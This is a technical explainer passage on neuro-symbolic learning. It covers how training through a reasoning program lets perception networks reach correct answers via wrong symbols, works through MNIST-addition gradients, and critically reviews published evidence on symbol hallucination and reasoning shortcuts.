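# Reasoning programs as supervision in neuro-symbolic learning, and correct answers reached through wrong symbols

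## How a neuro-symbolic system learns from answers alone

A neuro-symbolic system pairs a neural network, called the perception network, with a hand-written program, called the reasoning program. The perception network turns raw input, such as a photograph, into symbols, which are discrete, named features like a digit or "pedestrian". The reasoning program then computes an answer from those symbols by fixed rules. Papers often call symbols "concepts" and the reasoning program "prior knowledge" or the "inference layer".

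People usually train neuro-symbolic systems on inputs and final answers alone, because labelling the symbols in every input is expensive. The error signal then reaches the perception network only through the reasoning program. This is called program supervision, whereas symbol supervision means training on direct annotations of the symbols. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) describes program supervision as relatively weak, because a network can output wrong symbols from which the program still derives the right answer. The paper calls this symbol hallucination. A larger literature studies a closely related failure, the reasoning shortcut, in which the program is correct but the symbols have the wrong meanings. Both failures come from the training signal, as an example with single-digit addition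 shows.

### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced what became the field's standard exercise. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and the output is the sum of the two digits. For an image of a 3 next to an image of a 5, the training label is 8, and the individual digits are not labeled.

The perception network in their system is a small convolutional network with about 44,000 parameters. For each image, it outputs ten probabilities that add up to 1, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The reasoning program needs no training and is one line of logic: Z is the answer for images X and Y if X and Y each show a digit and Z is the sum of those digits. As *DeepProofLog* (2025) describes it, the usual dataset uses each of the 60,000 MNIST training images once, which gives 30,000 training examples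 for single-digit sums.

For comparison, Manhaeve and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network that takes both images at once and picks one of the 19 possible sums. It learned much more slowly and ended less accurate. A second version, which ran the same convolutional layers over each image separately, closed only part of the gap. The later journal paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), attributes the gap to the ordinary network having to learn a decision for each of the hundred combinations of two digits, whereas the perception network has to learn only ten digits because the program does the arithmetic.

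### What the program is supposed to buy

The first benefit the addition task suggests is that learning needs less data, and other tasks show this more dramatically. In *Scallop*, a paper on a neuro-symbolic programming language of that name, Li, Huang and Naik (2023) trained a player for a simplified PacMan maze. The player receives an image of a five-by-five grid and must reach a flag without touching a ghost. Its only feedback is a reward of 1 for a win. A perception network identifies what is in each cell, and a program plans a safe path. After 50 training games, the player won 99.4% of the time, while a conventional deep-learning player reached 84.9% after 50,000 games.

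That comparison somewhat favors the neuro-symbolic player, because its program already contained the rules of the game. As Li and colleagues point out, the conventional player did not have those rules and could not easily have used them. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of building in known rules, which is considerable. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a French research workshop, lists the saving in training data only as a research hypothesis.

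Neuro-symbolic systems are also attractive because their outputs obey the program's rules, which is especially useful where a mistake is dangerous. For example, a driving program can require the car to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If every answer has to pass through that program, the system cannot output "go" when its symbols include a pedestrian. But this guarantee covers only the step from symbols to answer, so the system can still output "go" if the network misses the pedestrian.

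The intermediate symbols also make the system readable. A user can look up which digits the network predicted, or whether it predicted a red light, and follow the rules from there to the answer. Marra and colleagues point out that this explanation is faithful to the program's computation but doesn't show how the network arrived at the symbols.

Finally, a network that has learned to recognise digits should be reusable for other sums. Manhaeve and colleagues trained a system on single-digit addition, made a small change to the program, and tested it on three-digit numbers without further training. The system still worked, though accuracy dropped a little because errors on individual digits compound. The ordinary convolutional network could not handle numbers of varying length.

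Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that only some of these benefits depend on what the symbols mean internally. A system can be accurate on its training task and produce outputs that obey the rules whatever its symbols mean. Readability and reuse, however, both require that "3" mean three, and the training data does not directly specify this.

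### From an answer to a loss

The network does not commit to one digit per image. It gives probabilities, and the system has to convert them into a probability for the answer. In the family of methods to which DeepProbLog belongs, the rule is to add up the probabilities of all symbol combinations that yield the answer:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \,:\, \text{program}(c) = y} p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the answer, $c$ a complete combination of symbols, and $p(c \mid x)$ the probability that the perception network gives to that combination. In the addition task a combination is a pair of digits $(a, b)$. Because the network handles the two images separately, the probability of the pair is a product, $p_1(a)\,p_2(b)$. Six pairs add up to 5, so

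$$P(5) = p_1(0)\,p_2(5) + p_1(1)\,p_2(4) + p_1(2)\,p_2(3) + p_1(3)\,p_2(2) + p_1(4)\,p_2(1) + p_1(5)\,p_2(0).$$

Training maximises the logarithm of this probability for the correct answer, averaged over the examples. Equivalently, it minimises the loss

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x).$$

The true digits do not appear in this formula, so the loss is zero whenever the network puts all its probability on pairs with the right sum, even if those pairs are wrong.

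The sum is trivial to compute for two digits but hard in general. Two fifteen-digit numbers involve 30 images and $10^{30}$ combinations. DeepProbLog handles this by compiling the program into a compact circuit of additions and multiplications, which shares work between combinations and makes derivatives easy to compute. For long sums, one can also work column by column and carry. These techniques compute the same formula with less work.

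### What the gradient does

The network's raw outputs are called logits. There is one logit $z_1(a)$ for each digit $a$ that the first image could show, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities $p_1(a) = e^{z_1(a)} / \sum_{b=0}^{9} e^{z_1(b)}$. Raising one logit raises the probability of that digit and lowers the probabilities of the other nine.

To find how training moves the logits, differentiate $\log P(y)$. The softmax has the derivative

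$$\frac{\partial p_1(b)}{\partial z_1(a)} = p_1(b)\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[a=b] - p_1(a)\bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same digit and 0 otherwise. Substituting this into the sum over pairs and dividing by $P(y)$ gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_1(a)} = q_1(a) - p_1(a), \qquad q_1(a) = \frac{p_1(a)\,p_2(y-a)}{P(y)}.$$

The quantity $q_1(a)$ is the probability that the first digit is $a$, given the correct sum. To compute it with Bayes' rule, one discards all digit pairs with the wrong sum, rescales the probabilities of the remaining pairs to total 1, and adds the probabilities of those whose first digit is $a$. Gradient descent then pushes each logit in proportion to the updated probability minus the old one.

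Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026), in *EM-NeSy*, prove more generally that the gradient of the loss above equals the gradient from computing the updated probabilities, holding them fixed, and training the network on them as if they were labels. So a system trained on answers in effect makes its own labels for its symbols, using its current predictions and the program. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, use the same difference between updated and current probabilities to study which symbols such training leads to.

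The formula for $q_1(a)$ also implies that the logit for $a$ goes up if $p_2(y-a)$ is greater than $P(y)$, and down if it is smaller. A digit's logit therefore rises when the network assigns its partner in the other image more probability than it assigns the answer as a whole. The direction of the change does not depend on whether the digit is actually in the picture.

### One training step

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 2, and the answer is their sum, 5. Early in training, the network gives the wrong digits more probability than the right ones. It gives the first image a probability of 0.2 for "3" and 0.5 for "1", and the second image 0.3 for "2" and 0.5 for "4". The remaining probability is on digits that cannot be part of a sum of 5, say 6 to 9.

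Only two pairs with the right sum have nonzero probability. The correct pair (3, 2) has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the wrong pair (1, 4) has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The answer's probability is their sum, 0.31, so the loss is −ln 0.31 ≈ 1.17. Given the answer, the wrong pair has a probability of 0.25/0.31, or about 81%, and the correct pair has 19%.

| Image shows | Digit | Probability before | Probability given the answer | Push on the logit |
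|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "3" | 0.200 | 0.194 | −0.006 |
| 3 | "1" | 0.500 | 0.806 | +0.306 |
| 3 | all others | 0.300 | 0 | −0.300 in total |
| 2 | "2" | 0.300 | 0.194 | −0.106 |
| 2 | "4" | 0.500 | 0.806 | +0.306 |
| 2 | all others | 0.200 | 0 | −0.200 in total |

The step raises the probabilities of "1" and "4" and lowers those of both true digits. The push on "3" is tiny because the probability of its partner "2" (0.30) is just below that of the answer (0.31), so "3" narrowly fails the test above. Its probability still falls noticeably because "1" takes a larger share of the total probability. Under symbol supervision, the same image would have produced a push of +0.8 on "3" and −0.5 on "1".

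Applying the pushes to the logits at full size, with the leftover probability spread evenly over 6 to 9, raises the probability of the answer from 0.31 to 0.39 and lowers the loss from 1.17 to 0.94. The network has improved by the only measure available, but the probability of the correct pair has dropped from 0.06 to 0.04. After two more steps on the same example, the probability of the answer is 0.58, of which the correct pair contributes 0.014.

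In real training, all logits depend on the same network weights, so a change for one image also affects others, and thousands of other examples change the weights at the same time. Some of these examples allow far fewer readings. Two images with the sum 0, for instance, can only be read as (0, 0). The original example does nothing to correct the reading of the digit 3. Other examples may correct it, depending on which sums the data contain and how far the network has already drifted.

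If the network had initially leaned towards "3" and "2", the same calculation would have strengthened that correct reading, which is presumably why digit addition so often succeeds in practice. Program supervision rewards any reading consistent with the answer, and it favours the one the network already gives the most probability.

### Other routes back to the network

Several well-known methods pass the answer back in other ways. The choice of method affects speed and which programs one can use. It matters less for the problem in the worked step, though some methods make that problem worse.

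The semantic loss turns the same sum over consistent combinations into a penalty. The network outputs both symbols and its own answer. Training combines an ordinary loss on that answer with the penalty, which grows when the symbols do not fit the answer. At test time the network answers directly, without the program, which is fast but does not guarantee valid outputs. Marconato and colleagues report that, for a network trained to the optimum, the penalty has the same effect on the symbols as the DeepProbLog approach, making them comply with the program.

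Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and replace "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic operations on those degrees. Training maximises the degree to which the symbols and the correct answer together satisfy the rules. This avoids the sum over all combinations. However, two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can lead to different losses, and for some rules the best score does not correspond to a true-or-false solution.

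Abductive learning works backwards from the answer. It takes the network's most probable symbols, looks for the closest combination from which the program derives the correct answer, and trains the network on that combination as if it were a label. In the worked step, the most probable symbols are (1, 4), which already add up to 5, so they become the label unchanged. This wrong pair therefore receives all the credit, compared with 81% in the exact calculation.

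Scallop, the language behind the PacMan experiment, speeds up the sum by keeping only the *k* most probable derivations of each answer. The default is *k* = 1, but Li and colleagues find that 3 is usually a good choice. In the worked step, *k* = 1 again leaves only (1, 4), while *k* = 3 keeps both pairs and gives the exact result, because no third pair has any probability.

ISED (infer, sample, estimate, descend) works with programs that cannot be differentiated or even inspected. Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues designed it for ordinary Python code and for programs that call a language model such as GPT-4 (*Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs*, 2024). It samples symbols from the network's probabilities, runs the program on each sample, and records which symbols led to which output. Each record is a small rule, such as "if the digits are 1 and 2, the sum is 3", and ISED computes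 a gradient from these rules. In the worked step, it would draw (1, 4) about four times as often as the correct pair, (3, 2), so a small sample may not include (3, 2) at all.

ISED and abductive learning both show that the reasoning program need not be differentiable. Marra and colleagues list the belief that it must be among the field's common misconceptions. EM-NeSy, the method of Seibt and colleagues, doesn't need a differentiable program either, because it computes the updated probabilities explicitly and sends gradients through the network only. Their experiments also tested what happens when training commits to the single most probable reading. On sums of four-digit numbers, the version that trained on the full updated probabilities, which spread weight across the possible combinations, reached 92.5% accuracy. The version that trained on the most probable combination alone averaged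 33.4%, with a spread between runs as large as that average. Seibt and colleagues attribute this to poor local optima, probably caused by the early commitment.

### From a slight lead to a fixed reading

The loss does not distinguish between readings of the images that are consistent with the supervision, and this is clearer when the supervision is even weaker. Marra and colleagues describe a variant of the addition task with three images and no known sum, where the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies this requirement. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a task on images of 0 and 1 in which a network that swaps the two digits fits every input and answer. No number of input–answer pairs from that task can distinguish the swapped network from the correct one.

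In *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*, Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) analyse the pull towards the current favourite in a simpler setting. They study classifiers trained with the same loss on examples that each come with a set of allowed labels instead of a single one. For a one-layer network and a single example, they prove that gradient descent moves all the probability to whichever allowed label starts with the highest probability, an effect they call "winner-take-all".

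Zombori and colleagues also tested whether a second example would correct the first. They gave the same input twice, once with the allowed labels A and B and once with A and C, so that only A fits both. They deliberately started the network with B and C ranked above A. With three possible labels in total, training found A. With ten, it missed A in 20% of 30 trials, and with a hundred, it missed A in all ten trials. These are toy networks with unfavorable starting points, so the percentages are weak evidence about practical systems, but the experiment shows that training can fail even when the data determine the right label.

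Researchers disagree about the cause. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) attributes it to the common practice of giving each symbol a separate probability. Take the rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once. With separate probabilities, the loss is lowest when the network is certain that red is off, or certain that green is off, even if the input contains no evidence for either. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that this bias comes from applying neuro-symbolic methods improperly. The theorem of Zombori and colleagues suggests that separate probabilities cannot be the only cause, because their classifier has a single set of probabilities over whole labels and still drifts. Separate probabilities limit which kinds of uncertainty a network can express, but the drift comes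 from the way the gradient distributes credit.

Once a reading is far enough ahead, it can become permanent. Gao and Jiang prove this for a model with two-valued symbols and a fixed set of image features, under the condition that any two consistent readings differ in at least two symbols. (Digit addition has this property because changing one digit of a pair makes the sum wrong.) For the network to switch its preferred value for a symbol, the probability of that value has to pass through one half. Under the condition, at most one of the symbol's two values fits with any given setting of the others, so at that point the total probability of all consistent readings is at most one half. Training steps of moderate size never lower that total, so once it exceeds one half, the reading can no longer change, whether it is right or wrong. In the worked example, taken by itself, the total exceeds one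 half on the third step.

Gao and Jiang checked the result on photographs of cats and birds in groups of four, with only the number of cats in each group as a label. For the 24 images, 9,216 labellings fit all the counts. They trained 96 classifiers, varying the starting point and how a correction to one image affects the others. All 96 fitted every count, but 93 mislabelled at least one image. They also tried three continuations of each run from the moment it crossed the one-half line, 288 in all. Some used update rules that had led to a different labelling when used from the start, but none of the 288 changed any label.

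Networks are not normally trained with frozen features and hand-picked update rules, so Gao and Jiang also trained complete networks on 1,024 images, using two standard optimisers, SGD and Adam. In 28 cases, both optimisers fitted all 256 counts after starting from the same network and seeing the same data in the same order. The two trained networks labelled the images differently in every case, with a median disagreement of 90 images. For each additional percentage point of mislabelled training images, accuracy on new photographs fell about one percentage point further below that of a network trained on the true labels.

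## The program pitfall and the evidence for it

In Gao and Jiang's small, purpose-built experiments, the classifiers fitted every count but still confused cats with birds. In May 2025, Stein and colleagues argued that networks also reach correct answers through wrong symbols on benchmarks that researchers routinely use to show how well neuro-symbolic systems work. They called this problem the program pitfall. When a reasoning program takes part in training, the perception network can learn to hallucinate symbols. Some of them knew these systems well, having helped to build Scallop and ISED.

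They attribute this to program supervision, which rewards the network for reporting a symbol the program needs even when the input does not show it. This pitfall is one of the paper's three arguments for taking symbols from large pretrained models instead of training a network for each task.

Researchers generally accept that a neuro-symbolic model can reach correct answers through wrong symbols. Marra and colleagues name shared meaning between network and program as one of the field's two major challenges. Experiments are needed to show how often the problem occurs and whether the program causes it.

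### What counts as a hallucinated symbol

Stein and colleagues define symbol hallucination more broadly than a reasoning shortcut. It includes any symbols that do not appear to be present in the input but lead the program to the correct answer, even if the program is faulty. With a faulty program, the true symbols may give a wrong answer or none at all, in which case only wrong symbols can give the correct answer.

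Faulty programs were added to the definition later. *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, used the same main examples but defined the term without mentioning faulty programs. A faulty program should be fixed, whereas a network that misreads its input under a correct program needs more information about the symbols.

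A reasoning shortcut is also a pattern across many inputs, such as labeling every pedestrian as a red light. Stein and colleagues count hallucinations for each input separately, so an error on one picture can qualify.

In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues instead describe symbol hallucination as a failure of language models prompted to produce both symbols and programs, and they say it does not stem from ambiguities in a fixed program. In the experiments of Stein and colleagues, however, the hallucinating network is the one trained through Scallop with a fixed, human-written program, and the prompted model is only the comparison. Prompted models may well hallucinate symbols too, but these experiments do not measure how often.

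### A leaf, a family and a blue sphere

Stein and colleagues illustrate the pitfall with three examples that compare Scallop with neuro-symbolic prompting. In neuro-symbolic prompting, a pretrained model, here Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, produces the symbols in response to a prompt, and a program computes the answer from them, with no training for the task. In each example, only Scallop's answer is correct.

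The leaf task comes from Solko-Breslin and colleagues. The network takes a photograph of a leaf and predicts its margin (the edge), shape and texture. A decision tree based on a plant database then uses these properties to assign the leaf to one of 11 species. None of the 330 training images or 110 test images has labels for the properties. For one leaf, Gemini predicted a smooth edge ("entire"), an ovate shape and a glossy texture. Scallop's network predicted a finely toothed edge ("serrulate"), an elliptical shape and a smooth texture, which led to the correct species. Stein and colleagues find it hard to tell from the photograph whether the edge has teeth, and they find the texture even less clear.

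The formula for the answer's probability shows how a network could learn to predict teeth that are not visible in the photograph. The sum includes only the combinations of margin, shape and texture that the tree assigns to the correct species. If all of these combinations for some species have a serrulate margin, every training photograph of that species raises the predicted probability of "serrulate", even if the edge looks smooth in the photograph. There are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible combinations and only 11 species, so the network can succeed by identifying the species from any cue and outputting one combination that the tree accepts for it.

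Two details in the original experiments make this plausible. Solko-Breslin and colleagues scaled the images down before passing them to the network, which probably made fine teeth harder to detect. They also trained an ordinary network to predict species directly from photographs, and it reached about 76% accuracy, against 80% for ISED with GPT-4 as the program. A network can therefore recognise most of these leaves without a program based on margin, shape or texture.

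The second example comes from CLUTRR, a benchmark of short stories about families. The network extracts the relations a story mentions, and the program combines them to work out how two people are related. In this story, Benjamin is Timothy's uncle. Timothy has a son, William, who has two daughters, Christina and Connie. The question is how Benjamin is related to Connie, and the dataset gives "uncle" as the correct answer.

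Gemini extracted every relation correctly, but the program could not derive an answer and returned "unknown". Scallop's network invented one relation, that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and got the others right. If that were true, Benjamin would be William's brother and therefore Connie's uncle, so the invented relation produces the expected answer.

Stein and colleagues attribute Gemini's failure to limitations of the program. The CLUTRR program that Li and colleagues describe has 20 basic relations, 92 hand-written facts about how relations combine (a father's mother is a grandmother) and three rules. Its possible answers don't include great-uncles or more distant uncles. But the dataset's label, "uncle", is also wrong. In the story, Benjamin is the uncle of Connie's grandfather, which makes him her great-great-uncle. A program that included this relation would still be marked wrong, and a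 system can be marked correct only if it misreads the story or reasons badly.

The third example comes from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each object has a size, shape, color and material. The question asks for the shape of the small red object to the right of the small gray cube. Gemini classified the small gray cube as large, so the program found no answer. Scallop's network classified a blue sphere as small, although it looks large, but the system still gave the correct answer, "sphere".

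The CLEVR program finds the small gray cube, selects the objects to its right, keeps the small red one and returns its shape. A blue sphere fails the color test whatever its size, so getting the size wrong had no effect.

This example fits the definition of symbol hallucination poorly, because the wrong size for the blue sphere did not lead to the correct answer. The answer would have been the same with the right size. The mistake looks like an ordinary recognition error that this question did not test. One misjudged sphere cannot establish Stein and colleagues' conclusion that the network has not learned the difference between small and large objects, and Gemini also misjudged a size in the same scene.

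### How often the symbols were true

To go beyond examples, Stein and colleagues calculated how often Scallop's network predicted the true symbols on items that Scallop answered correctly and Gemini answered incorrectly. If the rate were 100%, Scallop's advantage on these items would come from reading the input better, while a low rate would mean that it usually reached the answer through wrong symbols. They used existing symbol labels for CLUTRR and CLEVR, and human judgments for the leaves.

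| Benchmark | Scallop's accuracy | Gemini's accuracy | Largest possible share of items compared | Scallop's symbols true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUTRR | 40.0% | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| CLEVR | 75.0% | 76.5% | 23.5% | 14% |
| Leaves | 81.1% | 40.5% | 59.5% | 16% (human-judged) |

The fourth column follows from Gemini's accuracy, since the comparison includes only items that Gemini got wrong. The paper does not give the number of items compared for CLUTRR or CLEVR.

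Stein and colleagues conclude that Scallop's advantage over prompting comes overwhelmingly from hallucinated symbols. Examining the items on which Scallop wins is a sensible way to explain those wins, but Scallop has no overall advantage to explain on CLUTRR or CLEVR. It is 36 percentage points behind Gemini on CLUTRR and slightly behind on CLEVR, so these two results concern scattered items on which the less accurate system happened to be right. Scallop is ahead only on the leaf benchmark, which is also the only one of the three without symbol labels.

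The same paper includes a task that would have been a better test, adding five handwritten digits, because the digits come from MNIST, where every image has a label. Scallop reached 97.5% on this task and Gemini 81.5%, but the paper doesn't report symbol match for it. Hallucination is probably rare in Scallop's case, because getting 97.5% of the sums right requires reading about 99.5% of the digits correctly, if errors seldom cancel out. In one example, a digit labelled 2 looks more like a 1, but Scallop's network reads it as a 2. Stein and colleagues suspect that the network memorised the image, though the symbol is still correct.

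The figures in the table are also not general rates of hallucination, because they leave out every item that both systems got right. If the two systems make their errors independently on CLEVR, the comparison would contain about 18 of every 100 questions, and Scallop's network would have wrong symbols on about 15 of them. Scallop answers 75 of every 100 questions correctly. Depending on the symbols its network produced for the other 57 correct answers, between 20% and 97% of all its correct answers could involve wrong symbols.

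The comparison covers more of the leaves. The two accuracies imply that it includes at least 41% of them, which is about half of the leaves Scallop classifies correctly. If the 16% were reliable, Scallop would be using wrong symbols in at least two fifths of its correct leaf classifications. That would be a serious problem, so the reliability of the human judgments matters a great deal.

### Items on which a match is impossible

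Selecting items that Gemini got wrong has another effect, which is more damaging to the CLUTRR result. When Gemini reports the true symbols but the program still gives the wrong answer, as in the story about Benjamin, the item enters the comparison only if Scallop gets the right answer. Since the same symbols always give the same answer, Scallop's network must have relied on different symbols, which must be wrong. The selection therefore guarantees a match of zero on such items, no matter how well the network reads in general.

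Let $f$ be the share of compared items on which Gemini's symbols were true, and let $m'$ be the match rate on the remaining items. The reported match rate is then

$$m = (1-f)\,m'.$$

A result of 0% could mean that $m' = 0$, in which case Scallop's network misread every story in the comparison that it could have read correctly. It could equally mean that $f = 1$, in which case Gemini read all of these stories correctly and the error was in the program or the label each time. The paper does not report $f$, and its own CLUTRR example is the kind of item that counts towards $f$.

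The measure therefore depends heavily on how good the prompted model is. A prompted model that never misread an input would fail only where the program or the label is wrong. Every item in the comparison would then require wrong symbols, and the match would be 0% even for a trained network that read all other inputs perfectly. Repeating the study with a stronger model than Gemini 2.0 Flash could make Scallop look worse even if Scallop had not changed.

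This objection applies much less to CLEVR. Its images and questions are computer-generated, so the true symbols should nearly always lead to the expected answer. The low match may instead come from a strict criterion. Stein and colleagues do not specify whether the match covers every object or only those relevant to the question. If it covers every object, a scene with six objects has 24 attributes to get right. A network that recognised each attribute with 92% accuracy, independently of the others, would get all 24 right in $0.92^{24} \approx 14\%$ of scenes. Most of its errors would presumably not affect the answer, as with the blue sphere. The reported 14% is therefore compatible with a network that recognises most attributes correctly.

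The term "Scallop's symbols" is also ambiguous. Scallop can add up the probabilities of several derivations of the same answer, so the most probable answer does not always follow from the most probable symbols. Counting matches therefore requires choosing a way to reduce the probabilities to one set of symbols, and the paper does not describe this choice.

### The human ratings of the leaves

For the leaves, Stein and colleagues hired ten people through Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. The raters needed a high-school education and English as their first language, but no knowledge of plants. For each of the three properties, the researchers sampled 15 questions from leaves that Scallop got right and Gemini got wrong, and where the two systems disagreed about that property. The raters saw a description and a small picture to help them, and said whether Scallop's label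 was correct. Each rater answered all 45 questions, which took 6 minutes and 16 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per question.

| Property | Scallop's label judged wrong | Cohen's kappa | Agreement between two raters | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 58.8% | 0.32 | 67% | 52% |
| Shape | 60.0% | 0.34 | 68% | 52% |
| Texture | 46.7% | 0.05 | 53% | 50% |

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance:

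$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper reports only the percentages judged wrong and the kappas. The two agreement columns follow from them if all raters answered "wrong" equally often.

For margin and shape, most answers went against Scallop, but the majorities are small and so is the sample. Ten raters and 15 questions make 150 answers per property, but answers about the same leaf tend to go together. A rough correction, using kappa as the correlation between such answers, gives a 95% range of about 43% to 74% for the margin and 44% to 76% for the shape. Both ranges include an even split. (The 58.8% does not correspond to a whole number of answers out of 150, so some answers may be missing.)

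Two raters agreed on a leaf's texture only slightly more than half the time. Stein and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably determine texture from these images, which seems right. The low agreement supports their suspicion that the network reports properties the photograph does not show. However, it does not establish that the network's labels are wrong, and it casts just as much doubt on Gemini's. The categories may be part of the problem, because "smooth" and "glossy" are competing labels even though a leaf can be both. The two systems differed on these labels in the leaf example.

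The wording of the questions also matters because "yes" always meant agreement with Scallop, and the researchers treated "no" as agreement with Gemini. A rater who rejects "serrulate" might also reject "entire", but the researchers didn't ask about that. Some people also tend to say yes when in doubt, which would have favored Scallop and hidden some disagreement.

The paper does not explain how these ratings produced the 16% match. Raters accepted 41.2% of the margin labels and 40.0% of the shape labels, and the figure may be the product of these rates, which is 16.5%. If so, the calculation leaves out texture, which would have lowered the result to about 9%. It also assumes that errors in margin and shape are independent, and it applies rates from disputed labels to all the leaves in the comparison, although the two systems may have disagreed about only one property on many of them. Such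 a calculation would probably exaggerate how often at least one of the two labels was wrong.

It is also somewhat unclear what a true leaf symbol is, because the decision tree describes species while a photograph shows one particular leaf. Elsewhere in the paper, Stein and colleagues discuss a folded leaf that looks oblong. Scallop's network calls it elliptical, and they accept this as correct because the species has elliptical leaves. Their raters had to go by the photograph and might well have called the same label wrong. If a leaf's visible properties lead the tree to the wrong species, no system that gets the species right can match those properties, as in the story about Benjamin.

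### What a fuller measurement would need

The most useful check requires no new training. For CLUTRR and CLEVR, researchers could run the program on the annotated symbols and compare its output with the expected answer. Where the two differ, the program or the label is wrong, and the model can reach the expected answer only through wrong symbols. Researchers could report those items separately and calculate the match rate for all of Scallop's correct answers on the remaining items, including those that Gemini also got right. This would measure how often Scallop reaches correct answers through wrong symbols when the program works.

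They could then replace the wrong symbols with the true ones, one at a time, and rerun the program each time. Correcting Benjamin's relation to Timothy removes the answer "uncle", so that answer depended on the mistake. Correcting the size of the blue sphere does not change the program's answer.

Showing that the program causes the mistakes also requires a control. Scallop's network and Gemini differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of program supervision. Training Scallop's network on the same inputs with symbol labels would come much closer to isolating it. If that network made just as many mistakes, the program would not be the cause.

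Another test is to change the program and see whether the symbols change too. Solko-Breslin and colleagues have already done the training this requires. They trained ISED on the leaves with the decision tree as the program, and again with GPT-4 naming the species from the three properties. The accuracies were similar, at 82.3% and 80.0%, but the paper compares only the answers, not the predicted properties. If both networks had learned to recognize margins, shapes and textures, they should mostly predict the same properties for the same photograph. Large differences would suggest that the symbols depend on the program or on chance, and repeated runs with the same program could show which.

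Such tests should also include more than one training method. Stein and colleagues measured hallucination only in Scallop, although ISED was about as accurate as Scallop on the leaves. Marconato and colleagues expect reasoning shortcuts to arise however a system implements its reasoning step, but they may be more common in some systems than in others.

For the leaves, people who know plants should judge all three properties on the same photographs, drawn from the whole test set. They should see both systems' labels in random order, without knowing which system produced each one. They should also be able to answer "cannot tell", which would separate labels that contradict the photograph from labels that cannot be checked against it.

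## Reasoning shortcuts under a correct program

In the story about Benjamin, the program could not derive his true relation to Connie, and the expected answer was wrong. Researchers who study reasoning shortcuts exclude such cases by assuming that the program is correct, every training answer is right, and the input shows clearly which symbols are present. Even then, a network can answer every question correctly while attaching the wrong meanings to its symbols. For simple tasks, one can count these wrong assignments before training.

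### How the problem got its name

Researchers encountered such failures before they had a name for them. A 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues lists the original 2018 DeepProbLog paper and several SATNet papers from 2019 to 2021 among the works in which shortcuts occur. SATNet is a neural network layer that learns logical rules, such as those of Sudoku, from examples. It is a slightly different case because its rules can be wrong as well as its symbols.

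The name "reasoning shortcut" comes from work on networks that learn tasks in sequence. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, describe a network that decides whether two objects have the same color. It first learns with gray and red objects, then with green and blue ones. In the second task it can, for example, label green objects as gray and blue objects as red, and still answer every question in both tasks correctly. The mistake only shows when a green object appears next to a gray one.

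A month later, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) gave the first formula for counting shortcuts in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. According to them, most researchers then believed that the program ensures good symbols and that any problems are accidents of training. In May, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) developed a fuller theory of shortcuts and identified four causes in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) credits the May paper with the first characterisation of the problem.

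### Remappings

The definition compares the symbols that are really in the input with the symbols the network reports. A remapping $\alpha$ is a function that takes each combination of true symbols $g$ to the combination $\alpha(g)$ that the network reports for it. If the network reads everything correctly, its remapping is the identity, $\alpha(g) = g$. Let $S$ be the set of true combinations that occur in the training data. A remapping is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity and still gives the right answer throughout the data:

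$$\text{program}(\alpha(g)) = \text{program}(g) \quad \text{for every } g \in S.$$

The survey gives an example in which the training data contain only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 would misread all four digits but still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

Remappings simplify the problem by assuming that a network treats all images of the same digit alike. A real network may label some images of a 3 as 3 and others as 1, or split its probability between the two. For DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, Marconato and colleagues prove in the May 2023 paper that, under the assumptions above, every network with a perfect score is a probabilistic mixture of remappings that each give correct answers. If the identity is the only such remapping, a network with a perfect score must label every digit correctly. If there is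 a second one, there are infinitely many mixtures, although a network that predicts each symbol separately cannot represent all of them.

They also show that DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks share the same shortcuts, as long as the network predicts its symbols with certainty. Any remapping of the symbols that gives correct answers minimizes the loss in all three methods, so switching between them doesn't remove a shortcut.

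### Why more data cannot settle it

Suppose two different combinations, $c$ and $c'$, give the same answer, and $c$ occurs in the data. Let $f^*$ be a network that reads every input correctly. Define a second network, $f$, that outputs $c'$ wherever $f^*$ outputs $c$ and otherwise matches $f^*$.

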